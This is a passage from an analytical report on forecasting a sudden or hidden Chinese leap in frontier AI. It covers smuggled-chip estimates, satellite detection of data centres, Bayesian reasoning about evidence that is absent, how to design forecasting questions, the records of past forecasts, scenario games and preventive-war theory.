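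Companies in countries without reliable access saw a market. Sakana AI advertised its combination of public models as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Domyn, based in Milan, announced an open model for all 24 official languages of the European Union. Both were commercial claims, and neither company had shown that it could match Mythos on its own.

Beijing's reaction is harder to establish. In May, a month after Mythos Preview appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. He said China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. Mythos may have alarmed the Chinese government, but it may also have wanted such talks already, and Bessent had an interest in crediting the American lead.

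### Counting a country's chips

Chips limit what a secret programme could do. Analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022.

AI chip production outside China is relatively easy to track because it depends on TSMC, ASML and the three companies that make fast memory for AI processors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge in *How to Catch a GPU* that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. But foreign analysts can know that a Chinese factory exists and still misjudge how many of its chips work.

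Smuggling adds the largest error. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted by the end of 2025. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that. Epoch AI assumes that investigators had found about a quarter of all diversion, a rate influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. That would put the total at about 1.2 million, but Epoch AI lowers it to 530,000 because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China.

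The other method starts from the Chinese grey market, where selling the chips is legal. Reporters' accounts suggest that between 38 and 150 vendors operated in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This method gives an estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI combines the two methods to estimate 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The agreement between the methods is encouraging, but both depend on guesses about what nobody reported. Assuming that investigators found 10% of the smuggling gives a total eight times as high as assuming they found 80%.

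These figures also imply approximate national totals:

| Stock at the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| China, legal imports and domestic production | 1.2 million |
| China, smuggled | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| China, total | 1.9 million (1.5–2.8 million) |
| World | 22 million |

The range for China's total reflects only uncertainty about smuggling, and the total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If rented chips supplied 24% of China's computing power, as the Institute for Progress estimated, China could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s. That share should fall if the new American licensing rule works.

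Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which Epoch traced to particular companies. Most of those companies are American, so American companies probably own around eight times as much computing power as China has, though some of the American-owned computing power is in other countries. Anthropic, which has lobbied for export controls, also describes the democracies' lead in compute as substantial.

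Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace most of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But the limit applies only to chips whose owners are unknown, and a Chinese company could secretly train a model on chips it is known to own.

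### Looking for data centres

Satellite analysts recognise a data centre mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten show how this sign disappears as the site gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel |
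| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; the equipment fits in a 12-metre container |

The 10 MW threshold comes from a single study, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that deliberately hid a site might conceal 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

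American laboratories now run systems of more than 100,000 chips, so a site small enough to go unnoticed by satellites is too small to train a frontier model by itself. This limit would matter less if developers learned to train one model across many separate sites.

Electricity use can corroborate an image. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the power draw of about 100,000 H100s at roughly 130 MW. But foreign analysts seldom have Chinese utility records, and a state could generate the power itself, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce comparable amounts. Smaller loads are ambiguous even with good records, because a site that uses a steady 10 MW could be training AI, mining cryptocurrency or making chemicals.

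Most data centres that outsiders have not located are unlisted rather than hidden. Epoch AI's public catalogue of the largest sites, which it checks against permits, company documents and satellite images, covers only 15% of the world's AI chips. If an analyst can't match a Chinese company's chips to a building, that is weak evidence that the company is hiding them.

Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) draws on Chinese-language sources instead. Strider, a commercial intelligence company, found 207 AI data centres owned by Chinese organisations, 106 of them operating and 101 only announced. Two were outside China, in Jakarta and in Pasig in the Philippines. An analyst at an institute affiliated with the Chinese government had counted more than 250 centres that were complete or under construction by mid-2024. Either Strider missed some centres or the two counts used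 different definitions.

Strider and SCSP also found more than 750 exaflops of capacity, operating or announced, at 184 of the centres. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The total is equivalent to about 380,000 H100s if the centres' owners counted 8-bit calculations, or about 760,000 if they counted 16-bit ones, which are more precise and slower. The official target for AI was 105 exaflops by the end of 2025. But almost half of the centres had only been announced, so the total is a better guide to Chinese ambitions than to available compute.

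The search relied on sources that described a site as an intelligent computing centre or a supercomputing centre. This method can find projects whose owners want customers, subsidies or praise, but it would miss a secret one. It did find a facility that would be hard to recognise from above. According to The Washington Times, the report describes a computing centre about 30 yards under the sea off Hainan, a joint project of several companies under US sanctions.

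### Contracts, staff and publications

Procurement records can show what a data centre is for. Strider and SCSP linked at least 88 of the 856 organisations involved in the Chinese build-out to the military, the defence industry or entities under US sanctions. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on the Chinese military's purchasing documents. Such documents can show which chips a unit asked for and why, but they don't prove that the chips arrived, and the most sensitive purchases are unlikely to appear in them.

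Delivery delays in other countries might be a clue too. China makes many of the generators and transformers that American data centres use. According to a prediction in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, foreign customers would wait longer if China wanted more of this equipment for itself. The worldwide boom in data centres also lengthens waits, so a delay that affected only Chinese suppliers would be better evidence.

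A secret programme also needs staff. Beijing's limits on foreign travel by AI researchers could be a sign of one, but they could equally be a sign that the government fears foreign recruiters. A pattern in hiring would be stronger evidence, such as several specialists in large-scale training leaving different companies for an employer that publishes nothing.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he correctly warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Watching for such gaps produces more false alarms in AI, because companies often stop publishing to protect their products. An analyst would also have to follow particular researchers rather than national totals, because China publishes so many AI papers that fifty missing researchers would not affect the count.

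Mandatory disclosures can reveal internal models, but usually not to foreigners. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to send state officials summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. In China, companies need official approval to offer a generative model to the public, so a register of approved models leaves out those used only inside a company. Listed companies also publish accounts, which can show a jump in spending on computing but not what the computing produced.

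### Could a large programme stay secret?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a state could not reliably hide an attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at almost all mental work. The attempt would need the largest data centres, whose construction would be visible in satellite images. Rivals could also watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked to the Soviet Union.

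They allow that a project would be harder to distinguish from ordinary AI work if better methods greatly reduced the compute required, or if developers could spread the training over many sites. Algorithmic efficiency already improves quickly, so their argument becomes weaker each year for any fixed level of capability. It stays stronger for a programme intended to lead the world, because the compute needed for that keeps rising.

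*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading US laboratory. The report argues for much tighter security, so it may overstate the danger. If the claim is right, Beijing would be less surprised than everyone else by a hidden American lead.

Other writers take secrecy more seriously. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers an AI company whose models automate its research and become extremely powerful within a few months. It says the company could plausibly want to keep this secret, but also lists objections: the company might need customers to train better models, foreign spies would probably find out, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know.

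The risk of a leak also grows with time. A secret with a 5% chance of leaking in any month has an 86% chance of lasting three months, but only a 54% chance of lasting one year and a 16% chance of lasting three years. Some states keep secrets much longer. The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for about 16 years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a secret would need a less than 0.4% chance of leaking each month.

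The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of secret programme. Katzke and Futerman's argument is convincing for a huge new data centre built for one purpose, but a government would not necessarily need one. Perez points out that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent operate under close state oversight and have legal obligations to the state. If Beijing asked one of them to train a model privately in a data centre that also served ordinary customers, satellites would show nothing new. A hidden Chinese programme is more likely to take this form.

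Whether Beijing wants such a programme is also disputed. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout the economy, not to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. If he is right, a secret race is less likely but still possible. A state-linked institute in Beijing works openly on general intelligence, and its experts have argued for pursuing it at China's main annual political meetings.

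The most detailed public estimate of how much compute could go undetected comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. It estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) before the United States had unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both governments act competently.

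The scenario's median estimate for 2029 amounts to 1.5 million H100-equivalents because the world has about 200 million by then. The same percentages of the world stock at the end of 2025 would be between about 22,000 and 310,000, or at most a sixth of China's total. That could support a serious programme but would be far less compute than the leading American companies have. The estimates rest largely on judgement, and members of the project had different intuitions about them. They also assume that China is evading an agreement. No such agreement exists today, so China has less reason to hide chips and the United States has fewer ways to look for them.

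### What it means to find nothing

Analysts who look for a hidden programme and find no sign of it should lower their estimate that it exists, and lower it further if they would have expected to see something. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster starts with a 5% chance that a rival has a hidden programme and watches for three signs: an unexplained data centre, a large number of missing chips and a group of leading researchers who stop publishing. Each sign has a 50% chance of being seen if the programme exists and a 10% chance if it doesn't.

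None of the signs appears. If they are independent, the chance of that is 0.5³ = 0.125 with a programme and 0.9³ = 0.729 without one. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in light of evidence, gives:

(0.05 × 0.125) ÷ (0.05 × 0.125 + 0.95 × 0.729) = 0.9%

But the signs may not be independent. A single security service could have hidden the building, disguised the purchases and told the researchers to keep quiet. If all three always appear or fail together, they count as one sign:

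(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 2.8%

| Signs seen | Estimate if independent | Estimate if in effect one sign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| One | 7.5% | Not possible |
| Two | 42% | Not possible |
| All three | 87% | 21% |

Treating related signs as independent therefore makes a forecaster too confident in both directions. The mistake is most dangerous when several alarming reports come from the same source, because it makes a 21% chance look like near certainty.

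Good concealment also makes the absence of signs weaker evidence that there is no programme. If the rival could reduce the chance of each sign from 50% to 20%, seeing none of three independent signs would lower the estimate only from 5% to 3.6%. If it could reduce the chance to 10%, the signs would be equally likely with or without a programme, and the estimate would not change.

In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster suspects that Beijing Military City, a large complex under construction near the capital, may hide a data centre for AGI. He found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that China would conceal it if it existed. Possible concealment is a fair reason not to rule the idea out, but the lack of evidence is no reason to raise the estimate, because a search is at least as likely to find nothing if there is no data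 centre.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. A forecaster who shares Kuiken's suspicions might start at 20% and, after seeing none of the signs, end at 4% if the signs were independent or 12% if they were in effect a single sign. Someone persuaded by Chan might start at 1% and end at 0.2% or 0.6%, respectively.

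## Turning the evidence into a forecast

A forecast of a leap is useful only if people can later agree on whether it came true. "Will China pull ahead in AI?" is too vague for that. In July 2026, Kimi K3 came first in one ranking but was one to five months behind the best American models overall, depending on the index. Forecasters could have claimed to be right whether they had answered yes or no.

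### Writing a question that can be settled

A good question needs a country, a measure, a size of leap, a deadline and a record of what somebody expected beforehand.

| Part | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Which organisations count | Any based in mainland China |
| Measure | The index and the date on which to read it | Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 July 2027 |
| Size of leap | Points above expectation | 7 points, or six months of frontier progress |
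| Deadline | Latest date of public release | 30 June 2027 |
| Prior expectation | Whose forecast or which trend | About 165, from the best Chinese scores of July 2025 and May 2026 |

Together these give the question "Will an organisation based in mainland China release a model by 30 June 2027 that scores at least 172 on the Epoch Capabilities Index?"

A model could pass this test without taking the lead. The best American score was 162.5 in September 2026, and at Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year it would reach about 174 by the deadline. Forecasters therefore need to ask separately whether a leap will happen and whether the leader will change.

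The threshold should be larger than the likely measurement error, or it will often produce false alarms. DeepSeek's R1 was almost six points above its trend and would narrowly miss a seven-point threshold. Someone who wants a similar jump to count should choose five points and accept more false alarms.

A forecasting question also needs to define nationality. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by…*, a public forecasting question from 2024, counted an organisation as Chinese if it had its headquarters in mainland China, did most of its language-model work there, or was at least half owned or controlled from there. A foreign company with a Chinese subsidiary counted only if the subsidiary did most of the work on the model. Without such rules, forecasters could disagree about whether a model trained in Singapore by a Chinese-owned company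 counts as Chinese.

Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first as of…* shows how to specify a measure well. It names the leaderboard and the column to read, sets the time at about 5 p.m. Eastern Time on 13 November 2026, and includes a tie-break rule. An earlier version of the question needed a note because the leaderboard had changed its layout. Questions about capability indexes need similar care, because scores change as more test results come in.

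How far one country appears to lead in AI can depend on the measure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", based on scores from Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and Alibaba's scored 1,449. Arena's scale works like chess ratings, so people should prefer the Anthropic model's answer about 58% of the time. That is a small advantage, but votes on ordinary requests are weak evidence of who is ahead in cyberattacks or research.

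Forecasts should have deadlines close enough for forecasters to learn from the results. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, asked foreign policy experts about the world in 2035, so nobody can check most of the answers for years.

Finally, an analyst has to specify whose expectations a leap would exceed. The 421 participants in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* were recruited mainly through a newsletter and posts on X, and they expected human-level AI very soon. Most had some experience in AI, but usually five years or less. A result that shocked a panel of senior economists might not surprise these participants. To forecast whether a government will be surprised, an analyst needs that government's estimate, recorded beforehand.

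The wording of the answer also matters. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the launch post for a large panel of AI forecasters, noticed that one question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, but the report presented the answers as probabilities. The two can differ, since a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a much higher than 55% chance of winning the election.

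### A forecast in three parts

To estimate the chance that a rival takes the lead, a forecaster can start with the visible gap, allow for hidden leads, and add a yearly chance of a step large enough to close the gap. The numbers below are only illustrative.

Suppose the leader's public models are 7 months ahead. The measurement has a standard deviation of 2 months, which means the error should be under 2 months about two-thirds of the time. Both countries also have unreleased models, which adds another error of 2 months. If the two errors are independent, they combine like this:

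total error = √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 months

A true gap below zero would mean the rival is already ahead. Zero is about 2.5 standard deviations below the estimate of 7 months, so a normal distribution gives a 0.7% chance that the rival is ahead.

The rival could also catch up later, through a much better training method, a sudden supply of chips or a theft. If the chance of a large enough step is the same each year:

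chance within n years = 1 − (1 − chance already ahead) × (1 − yearly chance of a step)ⁿ

| Yearly chance of a step | Chance that the rival is ahead now or takes the lead within two years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 15% | 28% |

The yearly chance of a step is the least certain input, and the forecast depends largely on it. With that chance fixed at 5%, doubling the hidden-lead error to 4 months raises the two-year figure from 10% to 15%, and cutting the visible gap to 4 months raises it to 17%. Both effects are large, but changing the yearly chance of a step from 1% to 15% has a larger one.

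The record so far can't narrow down the yearly chance of a sudden leap by much. No Chinese model has taken the overall lead on Epoch AI's index since the start of 2023. Four years without such a step would be 96% likely if the yearly chance were 1%, and still 52% likely if it were 15%. AI Impacts' counts of large jumps in other technologies are no more precise, implying anything from 0.1% to almost 7% a year.

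A forecaster who cannot choose between annual chances of 1%, 5% and 15% can give each the same weight and then adjust for the four years without a step. The weights become 42%, 35% and 23%, and the chance of a step within two years is 11%. More than half of that comes from the 15% case, although it has the smallest weight. Further work should therefore focus on what could cause a large step and how likely each cause is, even if that is harder than measuring the visible gap again.

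The calculation assumes, among other simplifications, that the gap stays at 7 months until a step closes it. The yearly chance should rise if the rival steadily narrows the gap to 4 months, because a smaller step will then be enough, and fall if the leader speeds up.

A normal distribution also describes deliberate secrecy poorly, because a rival either has a large hidden programme or does not. In the earlier example, the chance that the rival had one was still 0.9% to 2.8% after a search found nothing. If such a programme had a 30% chance of being ahead, it would add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to the estimated chance that the rival is already ahead, which could be enough to double it.

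The same method, with the same errors, gives a 4% chance that the leader is already at least 12 months ahead, compared with a 0.7% chance that it is behind. A follower's government that plans around the visible gap is therefore more likely to be badly wrong than the leader's government.

None of these figures is the chance of a strategic surprise, which also depends on whether anyone finds out and what the government had expected.

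### How well forecasters have done

People who forecast AI progress have often underestimated its speed. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In April 2026, AI could complete software tasks up to 1.5 hours long 80% of the time, and the institute asked how high that limit would be by the end of the year.

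The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the length of tasks AI can complete: 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The experts had expected the length to double about every seven months. If it doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimates, it will pass six hours by the end of the year.

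However, METR had already evaluated an early version in March, so part of the apparent jump in May came from publishing a result for an existing model.

Forecasters also miss progress that someone could already have measured. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* describes a study in which experts and superforecasters did not expect AI to have certain dangerous biological capabilities before 2030. Further research by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, indicated that it already had some of them.

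Experts on the panel disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in expert forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median of 10% in the example above could come from a panel split between forecasts of 3%, 10% and 28%, and a government would want to know why the experts disagree.

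Some forecasts have been too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, describes an American company that automates its own research while a Chinese rival tries to keep up. A later review marked down its forecast of how much AI would speed up programming. The project said its starting estimate was too high because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. It now thinks the speedup in late 2025 was about as large as it had originally estimated for early 2025.

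The project argues that this made the grading somewhat harsh, since the effect did grow over the year. But for anyone who relied on the forecast, a wrong starting point causes the same trouble as a wrong growth rate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later revision of the forecast, still uses AI's current effect on programming as one of the main inputs to its model.

Few public forecasts about Chinese models have both a probability and a clear result:

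| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese model in Arena's top three within a year (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2024) | 24% in November 2024, 30% at the end | Yes, in January 2025 |
| Chinese organisation first on Arena's text ranking on 22 May 2026 (Good Judgment Open) | 5.7%, months in advance | No sign that it happened |
| Chinese lab first on a major leaderboard by late 2026 (State of AI Report) | Yes, with no probability | Disputed |
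| Chinese model scores 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027 (Sentinel) | 73% | Not yet known |

The first is the best available record of what forecasters thought before R1. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows a consensus of 24% in late November 2024, down three points from the end of October, although DeepSeek had just previewed its reasoning model. One participant had put the chance at 4%. R1 reached third place on 23 January 2025, and RAND gives the final forecast of its 88 participants as 30%.

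The crowd was not necessarily wrong, because it gave the event a 30% chance. But its forecast covered a year, and the event took less than three months. The crowd also missed the significance of a public preview, which suggests that R1 was partly progress that had been overlooked, even by people who earned points for noticing it.

Good Judgment Open's forecasters did better with their low estimate for May 2026. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* found that by about mid-2026 no Chinese model had taken and held first place on Arena's overall ranking.

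The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. The 30% forecast scores 0.49, and the 5.7% forecast scores 0.003, assuming the answer was no. The average is about 0.25, which is what someone would get by answering 50% both times. Two questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, so no forecaster of Chinese AI has much of a track record.

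The *State of AI Report*, an annual review run by an investor, shows why grading needs fixed rules. It predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake American labs on a major leaderboard, and specified on its prediction page that a win on a narrow subtask would not count. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) then counted the prediction as correct because K3 had come first in web design.

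It had also predicted in 2024 that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests. R1 beat o1 by less than a percentage point on each of the three tests the report lists, but was three points behind it on Epoch AI's broader index. The report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions since 2018. The predictions came without probabilities, so nobody can tell whether a 48% hit rate is good or bad.

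Sentinel, a group that forecasts global risks, gave a 73% chance (range 65% to 80%) that a Chinese model would score at least 160 by March 2027. The Chinese trend reaches 160 around the end of 2026, so this would not be a leap, and the forecast leaves a few months for delays. The group named a chip shortage as the main thing that could stop the trend.

### What scenario games add

A scenario game can show how several decisions might combine to produce a surprise. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the US and Chinese governments and large technology companies as they compete to develop extremely powerful AI. Each turn, every team chooses how to spend its research effort and takes up to two other actions. Teams can keep some of these choices secret, and all of them commit to their choices before learning what the others have done. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling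 dice.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players often stole model weights or research secrets, and their victims often found out only near the end. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, for example after a breakthrough became public. The Chinese government and company teams tended to plan and act together without being told to.

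Each of these suggests something that could close the gap in one step. A forecaster who compares companies one by one, for instance, might forget that Beijing could pool their chips. The games also make players choose under uncertainty, and the facilitators think this leaves people less confident in their original view of how AI will develop. That would help a forecaster whose ranges are too narrow.

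The games cannot show how likely any of these events is. Even if theft occurred in every game, it would not be certain in reality, because the designers gave teams the powers that make theft possible and the facilitators decided how well it worked. The three facilitators helped design the game, compared notes over the years and then wrote the study. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

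The players were not typical officials either. At least some participants in 39 games worked on AI or were training to do so, which helped with the technology. But 21 games took place in Britain, 7 in the United States and none in China. Many players were less comfortable playing Chinese roles, and it is unclear how accurately even the confident ones played them. The finding that Chinese teams cooperate closely therefore mostly reflects what Western players expect.

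The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly to shake players' assumptions. Actual progress was closer to the game's pace than they had thought it would be. This shows the value of exploring a pace well above the median estimate, though it doesn't make the game a good forecasting model.

Organisers could learn more by running the same game many times and changing one condition. If half the groups could see their rivals' research and half could not, comparing them would suggest whether secrecy makes players overestimate or underestimate each other. Forecasters would still need supporting evidence from real cases before putting a probability on the result.

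### Common errors and how to spot them

A trend based on public releases can mislead when developers change what they release. In 2026 Zhipu said it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, Sentinel reported. At the Chinese trend of about 10 points a year, a two-week delay would hide less than half a point of progress, while a six-month delay would hide about five points.

Signs that a developer may have a hidden lead include longer gaps between releases, access for selected customers only, and new models whose training data ends long before their release. An analyst who sees these signs should allow for a larger hidden lead. If the developer is still hiring and buying chips, a lack of releases is a poor reason to lower the estimate of its progress.

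Mirror-imaging means assuming that a rival thinks as you do. American analysts did this when they based their timetable for the Soviet bomb on their own project. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend red teams, in which experts act as the rival, but warn that these fail when the members don't understand the rival and act as they themselves would. They suggest asking scientists and engineers to work out how to reach a given capability under the rival's constraints, and even to build prototypes. For AI, a team could try to train a competitive model using only the chips a Chinese company is known to have.

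An analyst can suspect mirror-imaging if the forecast for Chinese models looks like an American company's plans with later dates, or if every scenario gives Beijing the same goal as Washington. Chan's view that Chinese policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy may be wrong, but a forecast should include at least one scenario in which it is right.

Several reports can also repeat a single measurement. The *State of AI Report* cites Stanford's finding that the gap has effectively closed, and Stanford relies on Arena scores. An analyst who cites both reports, the Arena scores and a news article about the Stanford report has four sources that all rest on the same set of votes.

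Suppose four estimates each put the gap at 7 months, with an error of 2 months. If they were independent, the error of their average would be only 1 month, and the chance that the rival was already ahead would fall from 0.7% to under 0.1%. If all four came from the same data, averaging them would leave both the error and the chance unchanged. Forecasters can avoid counting the same data more than once by tracing each estimate back to the tests behind it before combining any of them.

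Overcorrection is most likely in the first days after a surprise. In June 2026 Zhipu's GLM-5.2 "rocked the internet" over a weekend because it seemed to match models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). CAISI tested it the following month and estimated that it was about six months behind overall. If an estimate has moved a long way because of the developer's own results and the first users' enthusiasm, it has probably moved too far.

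A forecaster can limit this by weighting each estimate by 1 ÷ error². Suppose the earlier estimate was 7 months with an error of 2, and the first reactions suggest a gap of 1 month with an error of 4. The earlier estimate gets four times the weight:

(4 × 7 + 1 × 1) ÷ 5 = 5.8 months

The surprise should shorten the estimated gap by about one month, not six. If an independent test then gives a gap of 6 months, with an error of 2 months, the estimate becomes 5.9 months. If the test instead confirms a gap of 1 month, the estimate falls to 3.7 months, and a second independent test with the same result lowers it to 2.8 months.

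## How a surprise could lead to conflict

DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 alarmed Washington but led to arguments over chips and controls, not a military crisis. After a larger surprise, a government that expected a rival to become much stronger might consider preventive action, meaning sabotage or an attack to stop the rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have.

To get that far, the government would have to believe four things:

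1. The rival has made a leap, or may have made one in secret.
2. The leap will shift power between the two countries.
3. The shift will last.
4. Acting now is better than waiting.

Separate doubts about an apparent leap in another country's AI programme can combine to make a lasting shift in power unlikely. If an official sees a 50% chance that the leap is real, a 30% chance that a real leap would shift power and a 30% chance that such a shift would last, the official should put the chance of a lasting shift at only 4.5%.

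### Fighting now to avoid being weaker later

War harms both sides, so two countries that know roughly how a war would end should prefer to agree on that outcome without fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to agree. One of his answers is that each side hides its true strength and bluffs. Another is the commitment problem, in which a country that is growing stronger can't make a binding promise not to use its strength later.

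Suppose two countries are disputing something worth 100. If one of them fought now, it could expect to gain 60 and lose 10, so war is worth 50 to it. After its rival's leap, war would be worth only 20 to it, and the rival would have no reason to offer more than that.

If a tenth of the stake's value comes before the leap, the rival can give up all of that tenth, worth 10. After the leap, it will concede only 20% of the remaining 90, worth 18. The total of 28 is much less than 50, so the declining country fights. The rival would promise it a larger share to avoid the war, but nobody could enforce the promise.

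A small leap would not have this effect. If war were still worth 45 after the leap, peace would be worth 50.5, slightly more than fighting now. And if fighting cost 70, even a huge leap would not make war attractive, because war would be worth less than nothing.

Models like this usually assume that countries know how power will shift. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops that assumption and has each country estimate the shift from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but that the older models predict too many wars. *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that the conditions said to cause war must also exist between countries that never fight. A commitment problem between the United States and China would therefore be a possible reason for war, but not enough to predict one.

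### Attacking on suspicion

In the simplest case for preventive action, a state compares the harm it would suffer by attacking with the loss it would avoid. If attacking would do it 10 units of harm and the feared loss is 100 units, attacking leaves it better off on average when the chance of that loss is above 10%.

Poor intelligence can be enough to push a government over this threshold. In the earlier example, a forecaster started with a 20% probability of a hidden programme and found no sign of one, which lowered the estimate to 4% if the signs were independent but only to 12% if they were not. The government would wait at 4% but attack at 12%, even though it had found no evidence of a programme.

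Older theories attributed big shifts in power to economic growth, which is hard to deter. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large, rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in arms. In their model, one country chooses whether to invest. The other sees only imperfect signs of that choice and decides whether to attack before the investment takes effect.

If a country could see its rival's investment in arms perfectly, there would be peace, because the rival would know that arming meant being attacked. If it can't, the rival may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the result only when it is too late to prevent. The country knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that its rival is arming.

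In a simplified version, suppose a rival gains 100 if it arms successfully, but loses 10 by arming and 20 if it is attacked. The observer loses 100 if the rival succeeds, but can launch an attack that always works, at a loss of 10. If the observer detects arming, it attacks.

The harder choice comes when it detects nothing. If it never attacked in that case, the rival might as well arm. If it always attacked, the rival would not bother to arm and the attacks would be pointless. In equilibrium both sides are therefore unpredictable:

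chance of attack after seeing nothing = 1 − 10 ÷ (100 − 120 × chance of detection)

| Chance of detecting secret arming | How often the rival arms | How often the observer attacks after seeing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 18% | 75% |
| 70% | 27% | 38% |
| Above 75% | Never | Never |

These rates are far too high to use as a forecast, because real attacks harm the attacker more and are less reliable. But in each of the first three rows, nine out of ten attacks made after seeing nothing hit a rival that has not armed. That share would be even higher if attacking did the attacker less harm. If the attacker lost only 2 by attacking, a 2% suspicion that the rival had armed would be enough to prompt an attack, and 49 out of 50 such attacks would hit a rival that had not.

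Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the Iraq War in a post for the political science blog Duck of Minerva. In September 2002 Saddam Hussein agreed to let UN inspectors return after nearly four years, but their findings were ambiguous. Western governments could not responsibly conclude from their intelligence that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended. This uncertainty supported a broad consensus in Washington that Saddam intended to build a nuclear arsenal, and the United States attacked Iraq even though it had no nuclear weapons programme.

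That explains why inconclusive inspections did not reassure Washington, but it doesn't prove that uncertainty was the main cause of the war. *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) offers another explanation, in which the two sides' spending on arms made peace more expensive than fighting.

Debs and Monteiro also use their theory to explain why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea. In the simplified version, the greater the losses from an attack would be, the surer a state must be of its suspicion before attacking. North Korea could have responded by bombarding Seoul, and if that raised the losses from 10 to 60, Washington would have needed to be 60% sure of its suspicion.

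### Why the expected date matters

A government that fears a rival's programme can wait before attacking. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models one country working on a nuclear weapon while another can see its progress only imperfectly. In the model, unless the two sides make a deal, the observer waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks.

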